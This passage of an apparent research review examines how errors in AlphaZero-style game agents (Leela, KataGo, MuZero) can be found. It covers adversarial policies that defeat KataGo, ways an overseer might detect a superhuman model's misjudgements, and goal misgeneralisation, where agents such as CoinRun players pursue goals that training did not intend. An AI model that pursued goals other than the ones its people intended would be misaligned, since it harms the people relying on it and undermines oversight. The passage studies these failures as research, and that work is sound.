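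The engine must also run the replacement correctly. Before their comparison, Sandmann and colleagues checked the engine's priors against those from their own implementation, and the top move was the same in at least 99.58% of the puzzles.

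## What happens when the network's evaluation is wrong?

Swapping networks can show that the leaf evaluations decided a move, but not whether those evaluations were right. To find wrong evaluations, researchers need positions where they can determine the correct evaluation another way.

### Endgames with known results

Computers have solved every chess endgame with up to seven pieces, and databases called endgame tablebases store the results. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela with these databases in 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces. Each position allowed at least one mistake, meaning a move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

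Over all nine types of endgame, the raw policy of a strong Leela network made 47,586 mistakes, or about one in 435 positions. Searching with 400 simulations per move reduced this by 98.5%, to 714. A weak network from early in training made about 172,000 mistakes with the same search, far more than the strong network made without search.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the comparison to five pieces. With a queen and rook against a lone pawn, Leela's raw policy chose a move that gave up the win in about 1% of positions. In half of these, White was attacking the pawn, and human players would usually capture it.

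Haque and colleagues also followed the search in individual positions. For three of these, the table shows the network's initial numbers for the right move and for the mistake.

| Right move and mistake | Priors | First evaluations | Simulations until the search preferred the right move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to g1 wins, queen to a1 draws | 0.097 and 0.107 | 0.35 and 0.01 | A few |
| Pawn to d4 wins, king to b3 draws | 0.356 and 0.348 | 0.11 and 0.15 | About 2,700 |
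| King to d3 wins, king to c3 draws | 0.284 and 0.323 | 0.85 and 0.91 | About 12,000 |

In the first position, only the prior was wrong, and the search corrected it almost at once, as it does in most of the puzzles where Leela's last layer drops the solution. In the pawn position, the raw policy would have played correctly, but searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations chose the drawing move because the evaluations were wrong. After about 2,200 simulations, the tree was deep enough to confirm the win. In the last position, the network evaluated a drawn position at 0.91, close to a certain win.

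Go has no such databases, but a program can solve some endgames exactly by splitting the board into independent regions. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) uses such a program to test KataGo on 22 difficult puzzles that White wins by half a point. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58% of them without search and in 74% with 100 visits. As the number of visits rose to 102,400, the success rate increased and then fell.

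In one puzzle, KataGo chose a winning move after 1,600 visits and then switched to a losing one. In another, after 25,600 visits, it had spent almost all of them on a losing move and gave every move a winning chance below 40%, including the only move that wins. These puzzles are an extreme test because they are decided by half a point, the smallest possible margin. KataGo did better when it played out easier endgames against the solver, keeping the win in 90.8% of matches from one set and in all matches from another. Like the Connect Four and Chomp agents that Kong and colleagues trained, it plays strongly but not perfectly.

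### Stones that change nothing

Two positions can be equivalent even if nobody knows who is winning. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took positions from real Go games and added one or two meaningless stones, usually inside territory that one player already controlled. They used a KataGo search with 800 simulations to check that each stone was worth no more than a pass and that the winning chances stayed within ten percentage points of the original. They then looked for altered positions in which KataGo, with fewer simulations, misjudged the winning chances by at least 50 points or chose a move that reduced them by at least that much.

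In one example, KataGo with 50 simulations played a move that killed a large group of white stones. After two meaningless stones were added to the board, it saved four of its own stones instead, a mistake that amateurs can recognise. The network had given the killing move such a low prior that 50 simulations weren't enough to discover how good it was.

The table shows the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero games in which the researchers found at least one such failure.

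| KataGo's simulations per move | Wrong evaluation | Losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

These figures show that a small search repeats the network's errors and that a larger one corrects some of them. They don't measure how often KataGo goes wrong, because each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average and one failure among them was enough for the game to count.

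One-stone attacks on the network's move choice succeed partly because its input includes the most recent moves and its policy relies too heavily on the last one. Lan and colleagues averaged the policy with a second one computed from a reordered version of the game, which reduced the attacks' success rate from 84% to 58%.

The attack has a weakness as a test of play, because the altered history implies that KataGo has just chosen a pointless move. An attacker who could control KataGo's moves could win more easily by making it resign.

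### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues avoided this problem in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training an adversary that only places stones or passes, like any other player. They used AlphaZero's training method with two main changes. First, the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Second, when its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it took the move from KataGo's policy network. Its search therefore looked for lines that work against KataGo, even if they would fail against good play.

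The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. They started with an early KataGo network, moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved, and then raised KataGo's search budget in steps up to 131,072 visits per move.

Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but a small search was enough to defeat it. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained a second adversary with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

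The second adversary exploits an error about captures. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary places a small group, lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of connected stones, which the researchers call a cyclic group, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to defend the ring, and the adversary captures it, which usually decides the game.

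| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

KataGo used the no-passing rule in the first two rows but not in the last two. Without the rule, it lost 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, so the rule did not cause its defeats. All three settings with search use far more than the roughly 128 visits at which KataGo becomes superhuman. A move with ten million visits takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

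The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned its strategy from its games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, and won even after giving it nine free stones at the start. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another Go program, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, so other programs share KataGo's weakness.

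### Why a longer search often fails

For most of a game against the adversary, KataGo estimates its winning chances at over 99%. This estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The network therefore makes the same mistake in many successive positions, and averaging its evaluations can't cancel the error.

Suppose KataGo has one move that saves the ring, with a prior of 0.1, and another that loses it, with a prior of 0.9. The network rates the positions after both at +0.98, a 99% chance of winning. If a share x of the simulations through the losing move get past the capture and return −0.98, that move's average falls by 1.96x. With 4,096 simulations and c = 1.25, the formula for visit shares in the two-move example gives the saving move more visits once the gap between the two averages exceeds about 0.031. For that, only about 1.6% of the simulations through the losing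 move need to get past the capture.

The search thus needs little evidence, but it gets none until it reaches the capture. The same network whose evaluation misses the danger also chooses which moves to explore on the way there. When the search finds a line in which KataGo loses the ring, it tries another move that delays the capture. The network rates the position after that move as winning too, so the search has to refute the delaying moves one by one. If KataGo had ten such moves at each of its next four turns, there would be 10,000 lines to refute.

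Wang and colleagues measured how much search KataGo needs in ten positions from games it had lost with 1,600 visits per move. Pelrine chose the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won.

| Visits | Positions where KataGo ranked a winning move first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

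More search helps here, but the adversary in these games was an early version that had trained against at most 256 visits. The final version sets its trap further ahead. In games against KataGo with ten million visits, KataGo's last chance came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the games against smaller searches. When given one billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

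Those five positions came only from lost games, so they are harder than average. KataGo still won 28% of its games at ten million visits. Some of that improvement may come from making fewer rings rather than judging them better.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with cyclic groups, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks learned to beat the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether this defence and two others would hold against newly trained adversaries:

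| Defence | New attack | KataGo-style program's visits | Games won by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on more such positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, small inner group | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same network | Cyclic, many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
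| The same network | The same attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo gives up two stones expecting to recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The input marks moves that this rule forbids, so the relevant information was available to the network.

The cyclic attack's success rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo's search budget rose to 65,536 visits, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The table shows a much steeper drop, from 81% to 4%. Search therefore helps defend against some attacks, but how much it helps depends on how well the network judges the positions the search reaches.

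For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. After nine rounds, KataGo defeated all the earlier adversaries but lost to new variants of the same attack. Human players would see only slight differences between the variants and find them about equally easy to defend against. Training the attack that won 81% of games at 512 visits took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended network.

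The third defence tested an explanation suggested by Wu. KataGo's convolutional network represents the board by combining local patterns, so it may learn a local test of whether a group is safe that fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program won two of three games against professionals but was still vulnerable. They consider self-play training a more likely cause, because an agent that always plays against itself may never have to learn about these positions.

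Combining convolutional and transformer networks may still help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, reduced a measure of the cyclic attack's success from 70.4% to 23.9% by adding transformer layers to a convolutional network. Their test used 24 games from the original attack, so it doesn't show how the network would do against an adversary trained to beat it. KataGo's own defences failed against adversaries trained that way.

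### Would a person reading the tree have noticed?

Before the trap closes, the numbers in KataGo's search look like those of an ordinary winning position, with average values close to a certain win. A reader would probably not have noticed the danger from them. The estimate usually falls after KataGo's last chance to save the game, so a person who waited for the drop would intervene too late.

The tree's lines are more useful, because a Go player can check the position at the end of each line to see whether the ring is safe. Tseng and colleagues say that people can easily teach novices to defend against the attack. Readers would then be spotting the danger from their own knowledge of Go, and the tree would only supply the positions to check. Someone who trusted a superhuman program's 99% evaluation would have little reason to check them. None of these studies showed people the trees and asked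 them to find the error.

Lan and colleagues tested whether people could recognise mistakes. They showed three amateurs 100 of their examples, along with the move the agent had played before the extra stones were added. The amateurs recognised every losing move the network chose without search, but only 70% of those the agent chose after a search. Search tends to remove the obvious blunders, so the remaining errors are harder for a person to see.

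A large number of visits doesn't reliably show that a move has been evaluated correctly. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Black can force checkmate, starting with a check on f6. After 60 million positions, Leela had spent 92.5% of its search on a capture on e3 and 7.4% on the check. The check had received more than four million visits, but its estimated winning chance was only 4.9%.

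A second network can provide a warning if its training was different enough. In games against the first adversary, KataGo's value output after its final move put its chance of winning above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of those games. The adversary's own value output put the adversary's chance at 98.6%, close to its actual win rate, so an overseer comparing the two outputs would have seen the disagreement. Another network trained by ordinary self-play might have shared KataGo's error, since the cyclic attack also works on several other Go programs.

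Comparing evaluations that should agree can reveal some errors without any knowledge of the game. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares Leela's evaluations of a chess position and its mirror image, and its evaluations before and after a forced move. If the two evaluations are far apart, at least one must be wrong. The method can't detect an error that affects both positions equally, such as overrating a ring of stones in Go and its mirror image by the same amount.

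An overseer can also repeat the search with a larger budget. This would have exposed the mistake in eight of the ten positions that Pelrine chose, and in the endgames where Leela needed 2,700 or 12,000 simulations. It would have given false reassurance in the five positions where a billion visits were not enough. In the Go puzzle where KataGo switched from a winning move to a losing one, the larger search was wrong, so an overseer who sees the move change learns that the choice is uncertain, but not which search is right.

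## Is the tree still readable when the agent learns its own model of the rules?

A Go player who distrusts KataGo's evaluation can set up the position at the end of any line in its tree and look for an unsafe ring of stones. This is possible because KataGo uses the rules of Go to build the tree. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, runs almost the same search without the rules. It plays Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games, and learns from its own games what each move does.

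### Three learned functions

MuZero's model has three parts, all neural networks that DeepMind trained together:

- The representation function h turns the observations so far, such as recent board positions or video frames, into a list of numbers called a hidden state, s₀ = h(observations).
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state, (r̂ₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ).
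- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ).

The search encodes the real position once, at the root. Each simulation then follows the PUCT rule down the tree, and when it reaches a new node it runs the dynamics function g and the prediction function f once each. For a line of four moves, the program computes the hidden states s₁ to s₄, but never the board positions after those moves.

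Learning its own model of the rules didn't make MuZero weaker at board games. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, it matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, it also played about as well as AlphaZero when both programs searched for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training.

### What the tree no longer contains

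| | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| A node | A position that a person can set up | A hidden state |
| Moves at the root | Legal moves only | Legal moves only |
| Moves below the root | Legal moves only | Any move, legal or not |
| End of the game | The search stops and uses the exact result | The search can continue and uses the network's estimate |

MuZero can check moves for legality only in the real position, so it removes illegal moves only at the root. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network to give low priors to moves that never occurred in its training games. Training also teaches the model to keep predicting the same result after a game ends, in case the search runs past the end.

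If a line in MuZero's tree ends in checkmate, its value is probably close to +1, but that value is still an estimate, so the tree alone can't prove that a position is won. A reader can still see the move sequences, priors, visit counts and average values.

A node's value may also depend on the order of moves the search took to reach it. MuZero's network was built from 16 residual blocks, compared with AlphaZero's 20. DeepMind's explanation for MuZero's strength in Go despite its smaller network is that each step of the dynamics function may build on computation from earlier nodes. If so, two move orders that lead to the same position may produce different hidden states or values.

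Atari scores have no fixed range, so MuZero rescales each average value using the lowest and highest averages in the tree so far. If these are 10 and 30, a value of 25 counts as 0.75 in the PUCT rule. Anyone recomputing the search's choices therefore needs to know the range at the time of each choice.

### Why a hidden state need not describe the board

To train the model, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes its first position and applies the dynamics function to the next five moves that were actually played. It then adds up the errors in its predictions:

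loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error), for k = 0 to 5,

plus a small penalty on large weights. At k = 0 there is no reward to predict. The targets for the value and policy come from the game and its searches, much as in AlphaZero.

No term in this sum compares a hidden state with the real position, so the model can discard any detail of the board that doesn't help it predict rewards, values and policies. Researchers call a model trained to predict these quantities value-equivalent.

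In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained small MuZero agents, with hidden states of four or eight numbers, on MountainCar, a task in which a car has to get up a hill. They took a successful run and encoded every real state with h. Then they encoded only the first state and imagined the rest with g, using the same actions. The two paths should coincide, but the imagined one usually drifted into a different region of the hidden space.

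The agents could still use their imagined states, and they continued to solve the task when they saw the real state only once every ten steps. The drift matters more for a person trying to read the tree, because a probe fitted to encoded positions may be inaccurate on imagined ones, and every node below the root is imagined.

### Turning hidden states back into pictures

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero agents with a decoder, an extra network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen. The agents played 9×9 Go, 15×15 Gomoku, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They had small networks and trained with only 16 to 18 simulations per move.

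In the board games, the decoded stones were accurate after a few imagined moves and blurred after 20. The Atari pictures were worse, and the decoder could not show the ball in Breakout even from an encoded real screen. Moving objects became less accurate with each imagined step. Whole games imagined from the first state stayed close to the real course of play in the board games but strayed from it in the Atari games. Imagined Atari states were reliable for about five steps, the length of the sequences used in training. In all five games, positions unlike those in recent training games were decoded less accurately.

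Guei and colleagues also decoded a complete Gomoku search tree. The decoded pictures of legal positions were clear, but those of impossible positions were blurry. In one impossible position, the program had placed a stone on an occupied point. In another, Black had already won with five in a row, but the search had continued until White also had five.

White's late five in a row didn't change the value, which still favoured Black. Over 500 games, the value stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. Nodes past the end became more common as the game neared its finish and as the search budget grew. Near the end of a Gomoku game, a reader may therefore see many positions in the tree that can't occur, although the averages that include them are still roughly right.

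### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The search can tolerate an inaccurate model if the errors cancel when it averages them. Guei and colleagues compared the values of imagined positions with those of the real ones, both individually and averaged over 15 and 30 successive steps. In Go, averaging reduced the error considerably because the model overrated some positions and underrated others. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference because the errors were consistently in the same direction, but they stayed within a limited range.

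More search improved the Go and Gomoku agents and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already had the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the budget reached thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues suspect that the accumulated errors eventually harmed the search. The average Atari score of DeepMind's much stronger agents stopped improving at around 100 simulations, which is a milder version of the same pattern.

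### The model is worst on the moves that the agent rejects

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured the model's predictions of reward instead of its pictures. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole, in which a cart balances a pole, and on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 agents on Breakout. For a sequence of h actions, the error was

|Σ γᵏrₖ − Σ γᵏr̂ₖ|, for k = 0 to h − 1,

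where rₖ is the real reward, r̂ₖ is the predicted one and γ is a discount just below 1. For the agents' own way of playing, errors were close to zero over short sequences and grew with length.

The researchers then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. In all three games, the model's error was larger on average for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern became clearer with training, possibly because the agents settled on fewer kinds of play.

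To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues ran the search with the learned model and with the true rules. They replaced the value network with random playouts, so that its judgement couldn't hide the model's errors. They also ran both versions with equal priors for all actions:

| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Learned model, normal priors | Better than the raw policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout |
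| Learned model, equal priors | Some success in Cart Pole, complete failure in the other two |
| True rules, normal priors | Much larger gains over the raw policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander |

The priors therefore also keep MuZero's search among actions whose effects the model has learned. In a further test on Cart Pole, the model made smaller errors on the sequences searched with the normal priors than on those searched with equal priors.

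This makes MuZero's tree less useful for explaining why the agent didn't choose a particular move. Baier and Kaisers proposed running extra simulations for a neglected move, but these are less reliable here because they explore the sequences that the model predicts worst. A low value may mean that the move is bad or that the model predicts poorly what follows it. The problem is probably smaller in Go, where DeepMind's agent searched as well as one with the true rules, but He and colleagues did not test any board games.

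### Training the hidden state to be readable

One remedy is to add a term to the training loss that ties the hidden state to the environment. A decoder does this by penalising the difference between the decoded picture and the real observation. The effect on Guei and colleagues' agents was small or inconsistent:

| Game | Measure | With decoder | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | Elo rating | 1,089 | 1,000 |
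| Gomoku | Elo rating | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | Score | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | Score | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | Score | 19.65 | 20.07 |

The gain in Go isn't good evidence that the decoder helps. When the researchers varied the weights of the extra loss terms, the agent's rating ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend. Hamrick and colleagues also added a decoder to some of their MuZero agents, and performance changed little.

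The decoder's main limitation is that it changes the agent it is supposed to explain, because training pushes the hidden state to contain the whole board. Clear pictures therefore show that a MuZero agent can keep a readable board in its hidden state while it plans, but not that DeepMind's original agents did. A blurry picture, like a probe's low score, doesn't prove that the information is missing.

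A consistency term penalises the distance between each imagined hidden state and the state that h computes from the real observation. De Vries and colleagues tested this term and a decoder. Neither improved play in Cart Pole, where standard MuZero solved the task in about 75% of runs. Both sped up learning in MountainCar, where rewards are rarer, and the consistency term helped more. One agent trained with it solved the task after seeing only the first state and imagining up to 200 steps, but the researchers ran that test only once.

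Later agents show that reconstruction doesn't guarantee accurate planning. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three newer systems that plan or learn with hidden states. They calculated the r² between the hidden states each system predicted several steps ahead and those encoded from the real observations. In a task where a cart must swing a pole upright, DreamerV3, which learns to reconstruct its observations, had an r² of 95% after ten steps when given the exact physical state, but only 64% when given images.

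Good play doesn't guarantee an accurate model either. One version of TD-MPC2, a system that learns without reconstruction, earned a reward of 865 on the same task, close to the 878 it earned with the exact state, but its r² after 30 steps was 5%. The researchers suggest that the policy and value networks may compensate for the model's errors. Across the tasks, probes usually recovered positions from the hidden states well, but speeds much less accurately. A decoded picture might therefore show the pole in the right place while the model has its speed wrong.

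### Nodes made of text or named facts

Another approach is to make the nodes themselves readable. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters on chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. Given a board as text and a move, the model writes out the next board, the legal moves and their values. An AlphaZero-style search uses these outputs instead of a game engine and reaches grandmaster level in chess while considering roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision.

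A person can read the board at each node of this tree, but the board can still be wrong. The program discards a node if the model's text doesn't fit the required format, which won't catch a correctly formatted board with a bishop on the wrong square. The model also learned from positions that conventional game engines had evaluated, so the method suits games that have such engines.

Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, went further and supplied the rules as logical formulas. Their network only has to recognise named facts in the first picture, such as which cell the agent is in. The program then applies the rules to these facts. In a puzzle about sliding on ice, this system solved every test case from the first picture alone, while a neural model that saw a new picture every five actions solved 69%. When the plan could be no longer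 than the shortest solution, the system still solved every case and the neural model solved 3.6%.

A probe could read the neural model's encoded states almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell as the model predicted further ahead. The logical version avoided this because it applied exact rules at every step. But it needs complete rules, no randomness and a state that is fully visible in one picture. Anyone with all of that could run an AlphaZero-style search on the rules directly, so the method doesn't help in the situations MuZero was designed for.

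### Replaying a line through the true rules

Often the agent lacks the rules but the person reading its tree has them. In chess or Go, the reader can replay any line from MuZero's tree on a real board, whether or not the hidden states are readable. This takes three steps:

1. Play the line's moves from the current position, and stop at the first illegal move or at the end of the game.
2. Encode the real position at that point with h, and evaluate it with f.
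3. Compare the result with the value f gave the imagined hidden state at the same node.

The comparison separates errors in the learned rules from errors in the network's evaluation. Suppose the network valued the imagined state at +0.60 but values the real position at +0.10. The difference of 0.50 arose in the imagined moves, so the learned rules are at fault. If both values are +0.60 and the position is actually lost, the learned rules caused no visible error, and the network misjudged the position, as KataGo misjudged its rings of stones.

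Replay can also show that the search spent simulations on an illegal reply or continued a line past checkmate. Replay doesn't show what the hidden state contained, so even if a line makes sense on the board, its value may come from something else.

Video games allow the same test if the emulator can save a state and return to it. If the game includes chance, such as ghosts that move at random, one replay shows only one possible outcome, so the reader has to repeat it many times. The 2019 version of MuZero predicts a single next state for each action, so its tree doesn't show the range of outcomes.

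A robot usually can't return to an earlier moment and try another action. Its operators can compare the model's predictions with what happened after the action the robot took, but they can't do this for the actions it rejected. Results from He and colleagues suggest that the model is least accurate for those rejected actions.

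## Do lessons from board games carry over to agents with open-ended goals?

MuZero has to learn what its moves do, but not what counts as winning, because the game itself supplies the result or score. Agents that answer questions or run errands often lack this advantage, because nobody can write a program that decides whether an answer was helpful.

### What a board game supplies

The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, when the game ends and who has won, and a short program can apply them without any judgement. AlphaZero's value output therefore estimates something definite, the average result of games that the agent plays against itself. An evaluation of +0.60 can be checked by having the agent play itself a few hundred times from that position and averaging the results. With seven pieces or fewer on the board, a tablebase gives the result under perfect play.

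For tasks without such rules, developers often collect human judgements and train a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an outcome. An agent that searches can use these predictions as its leaf evaluations. Let v̂ be a leaf evaluation, R̂ the reward model's score for the final outcome and R the outcome's real worth to the people concerned. With E standing for the average over the ways things may turn out, the error in the evaluation is

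v̂ − E[R] = (v̂ − E[R̂]) + (E[R̂] − E[R]).

The first bracket is a prediction error, which continuing to the end exposes. The second is an error about what is good, and it is zero in chess because the rules define the result. Suppose an agent evaluates a plan at 0.8, carries it out, and the reward model scores the outcome at 0.8, while careful human judges would give it 0.3. The agent predicted the reward model's score exactly, but its evaluation is still 0.5 too high, and searching to the end would not reveal the mistake.

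Some tasks have both a reward model and an exact test. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) describes such a setting, in which a verifier labels each answer 1 or 0 and the reward model is only a proxy for that label. The two are linked by

h(r) = Pr(V = 1 | R̂ = r),

the probability that an answer with score r passes the verifier. If only 40% of the answers with a score of 0.9 pass, a developer knows to discount the score. Without a verifier, nobody can measure h, and a person reading a tree of such scores doesn't know how far to trust them.

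### A draw that a grandmaster would avoid

Even an exact objective may not match what a player wants. In one of the puzzles Schut and colleagues gave to grandmasters, AlphaZero played Black in a drawn queen endgame and pushed a pawn to g4. Its main line continues with an exchange of that pawn and a series of queen checks, and ends in a draw.

The grandmaster agreed that the position was drawn but called the pawn push wrong in practice because it removed any chance that White would go wrong. Many other moves, such as queen to d2, also held the draw without risk for Black, and White would still have had to find accurate replies.

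Schut and colleagues attribute the difference to AlphaZero's objective. AlphaZero learned to predict the expected outcome and assumes an opponent as strong as itself, so it values two drawing moves equally even if one requires a much more precise defence from the opponent. Suppose a human playing White would lose one game in ten after the queen move and none after the pawn move. Against that person, the queen move is worth +0.10 to Black and the pawn move 0. In AlphaZero's tree both are worth about 0, because the same network chooses the replies for White. If every move had exactly the same value, the formula for visit shares would return the network's priors unchanged, so the priors alone would determine the choice.

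The tree explains this decision well, since its line ends in the predicted draw. The disagreement is about the aim, which can be stated in one sentence. To make AlphaZero play for practical chances, a programmer could try taking the opponent's moves from a network that predicts human play.

AlphaZero's objective also does not depend on the length of the game. In another puzzle, a grandmaster chose a bishop sacrifice on h7 that forces a draw, while AlphaZero made a quiet pawn move and kept its advantage. The grandmaster later called the sacrifice too emotional. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) makes a similar remark about a game in which stalemate counts as a win. When White is clearly winning, the commentary mentions a good and tempting rook check and adds that AlphaZero is "only optimised for achieving an end result".

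### Goals that training did not intend

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent learns a goal that fits the training objective during training but departs from it afterwards. The paper distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which the objective itself fails to capture what people want.

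The standard examples come from experiments that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. As *Institutional AI* (2026) describes them, agents learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past it to the end. Agents trained in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. Other agents trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, they collected all the keys, although they needed only half.

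The reward in CoinRun was as exact as the result of a chess game. After training, however, the CoinRun agent acts on what its network has learned without using the reward, while AlphaZero's search still applies the rules in every game. If AlphaZero's network had learned to prefer a pattern that usually accompanies checkmate, a search that reached the end of the game would correct that mistake. Far from the end, AlphaZero has the same weakness as the CoinRun agent, as KataGo's misjudged rings of stones show.

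Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the training history predicts which goal an agent will pursue. Their agents moved through small mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agents received a reward of +1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained on a single object, and another 96 trained on one object and then on a second. Brown and Young then put two objects in a maze, ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

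Training did not teach the agents how to choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object an Elo rating, treating objects as players and each choice as a game. For 89.7% of held-out pairs, the ratings correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Agents generally cared more about shape than colour. They kept their goals from the first stage of training after the second, even if the second object shared no feature with the first. When the two objects did share a feature, the agent's preference for it became stronger and kept the agent from valuing the new object's other feature. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore produce different preferences.

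These agents are tiny and have no search, so the results don't show how a large system's goals develop. They do show that the final reward may be a poor guide to an agent's preferences in new situations. If an AlphaZero-style search used such a network for its leaf evaluations, the tree would show high values for lines that lead to red crosses, but not that the preference came from an earlier stage of training.

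One remedy is to change which situations the agent practises on. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the highest average reward with training to minimise the worst regret, which is the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible one. If the coin is in an unusual place in one level out of 1,000, an agent that always runs to the right loses only 0.1% of the average reward, so average-reward training hardly penalises it. But its regret in that level is the entire reward. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible under approximate training for the average but not for minimax regret. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find the policy the theory calls for.

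### When a learned evaluator guides a search

Language models that solve mathematics problems can be compared directly with AlphaZero. Each node in the search tree is a partial solution, and each branch is a possible next step of reasoning. The language model serves as the policy by proposing steps, and another network, often a process reward model, scores the partial solutions.

A proof search tree omits more than a chess tree does because it holds only the steps that the language model proposed. Nobody can list every possible sentence of a proof the way AlphaZero lists its legal moves.

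*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tests whether search helps in this setting, using a seven-billion-parameter language model and its matching process reward model on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The simplest method, best-of-8, generates eight complete solutions and picks the one with the highest score.

| Method | Average accuracy |
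|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the score at the end of each solution | 72.7% |
| Beam search, which keeps the best four partial solutions at each step | 71.9% |
| Majority vote among eight solutions | 71.4% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution | 46.0% |
| At least one of eight solutions correct | 79.8% |

Neither MCTS nor beam search beat best-of-8, although both generated far more text. The last row shows that the language model often found a correct solution that the evaluator did not rank first. The evaluator was also less reliable early in a solution. Its score had a correlation of about 0.5 with the correctness of the final answer near the end, and 0.37 ten steps earlier. This may explain why MCTS did better than the greedy search, since this version of MCTS wrote each solution out to the end and averaged only the final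 scores. Even those scores were estimates, unlike the result of a finished chess game.

A larger search can make the comparison worse. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the finished solutions is correct. They compared beam search with repeated sampling, which writes the same number of solutions with no guidance. One of their evaluators estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, which is close to what AlphaZero's value output does. With this evaluator, the search's coverage differed from that of repeated sampling as follows:

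| Difficulty of the problems | One solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6% | −3.1% |
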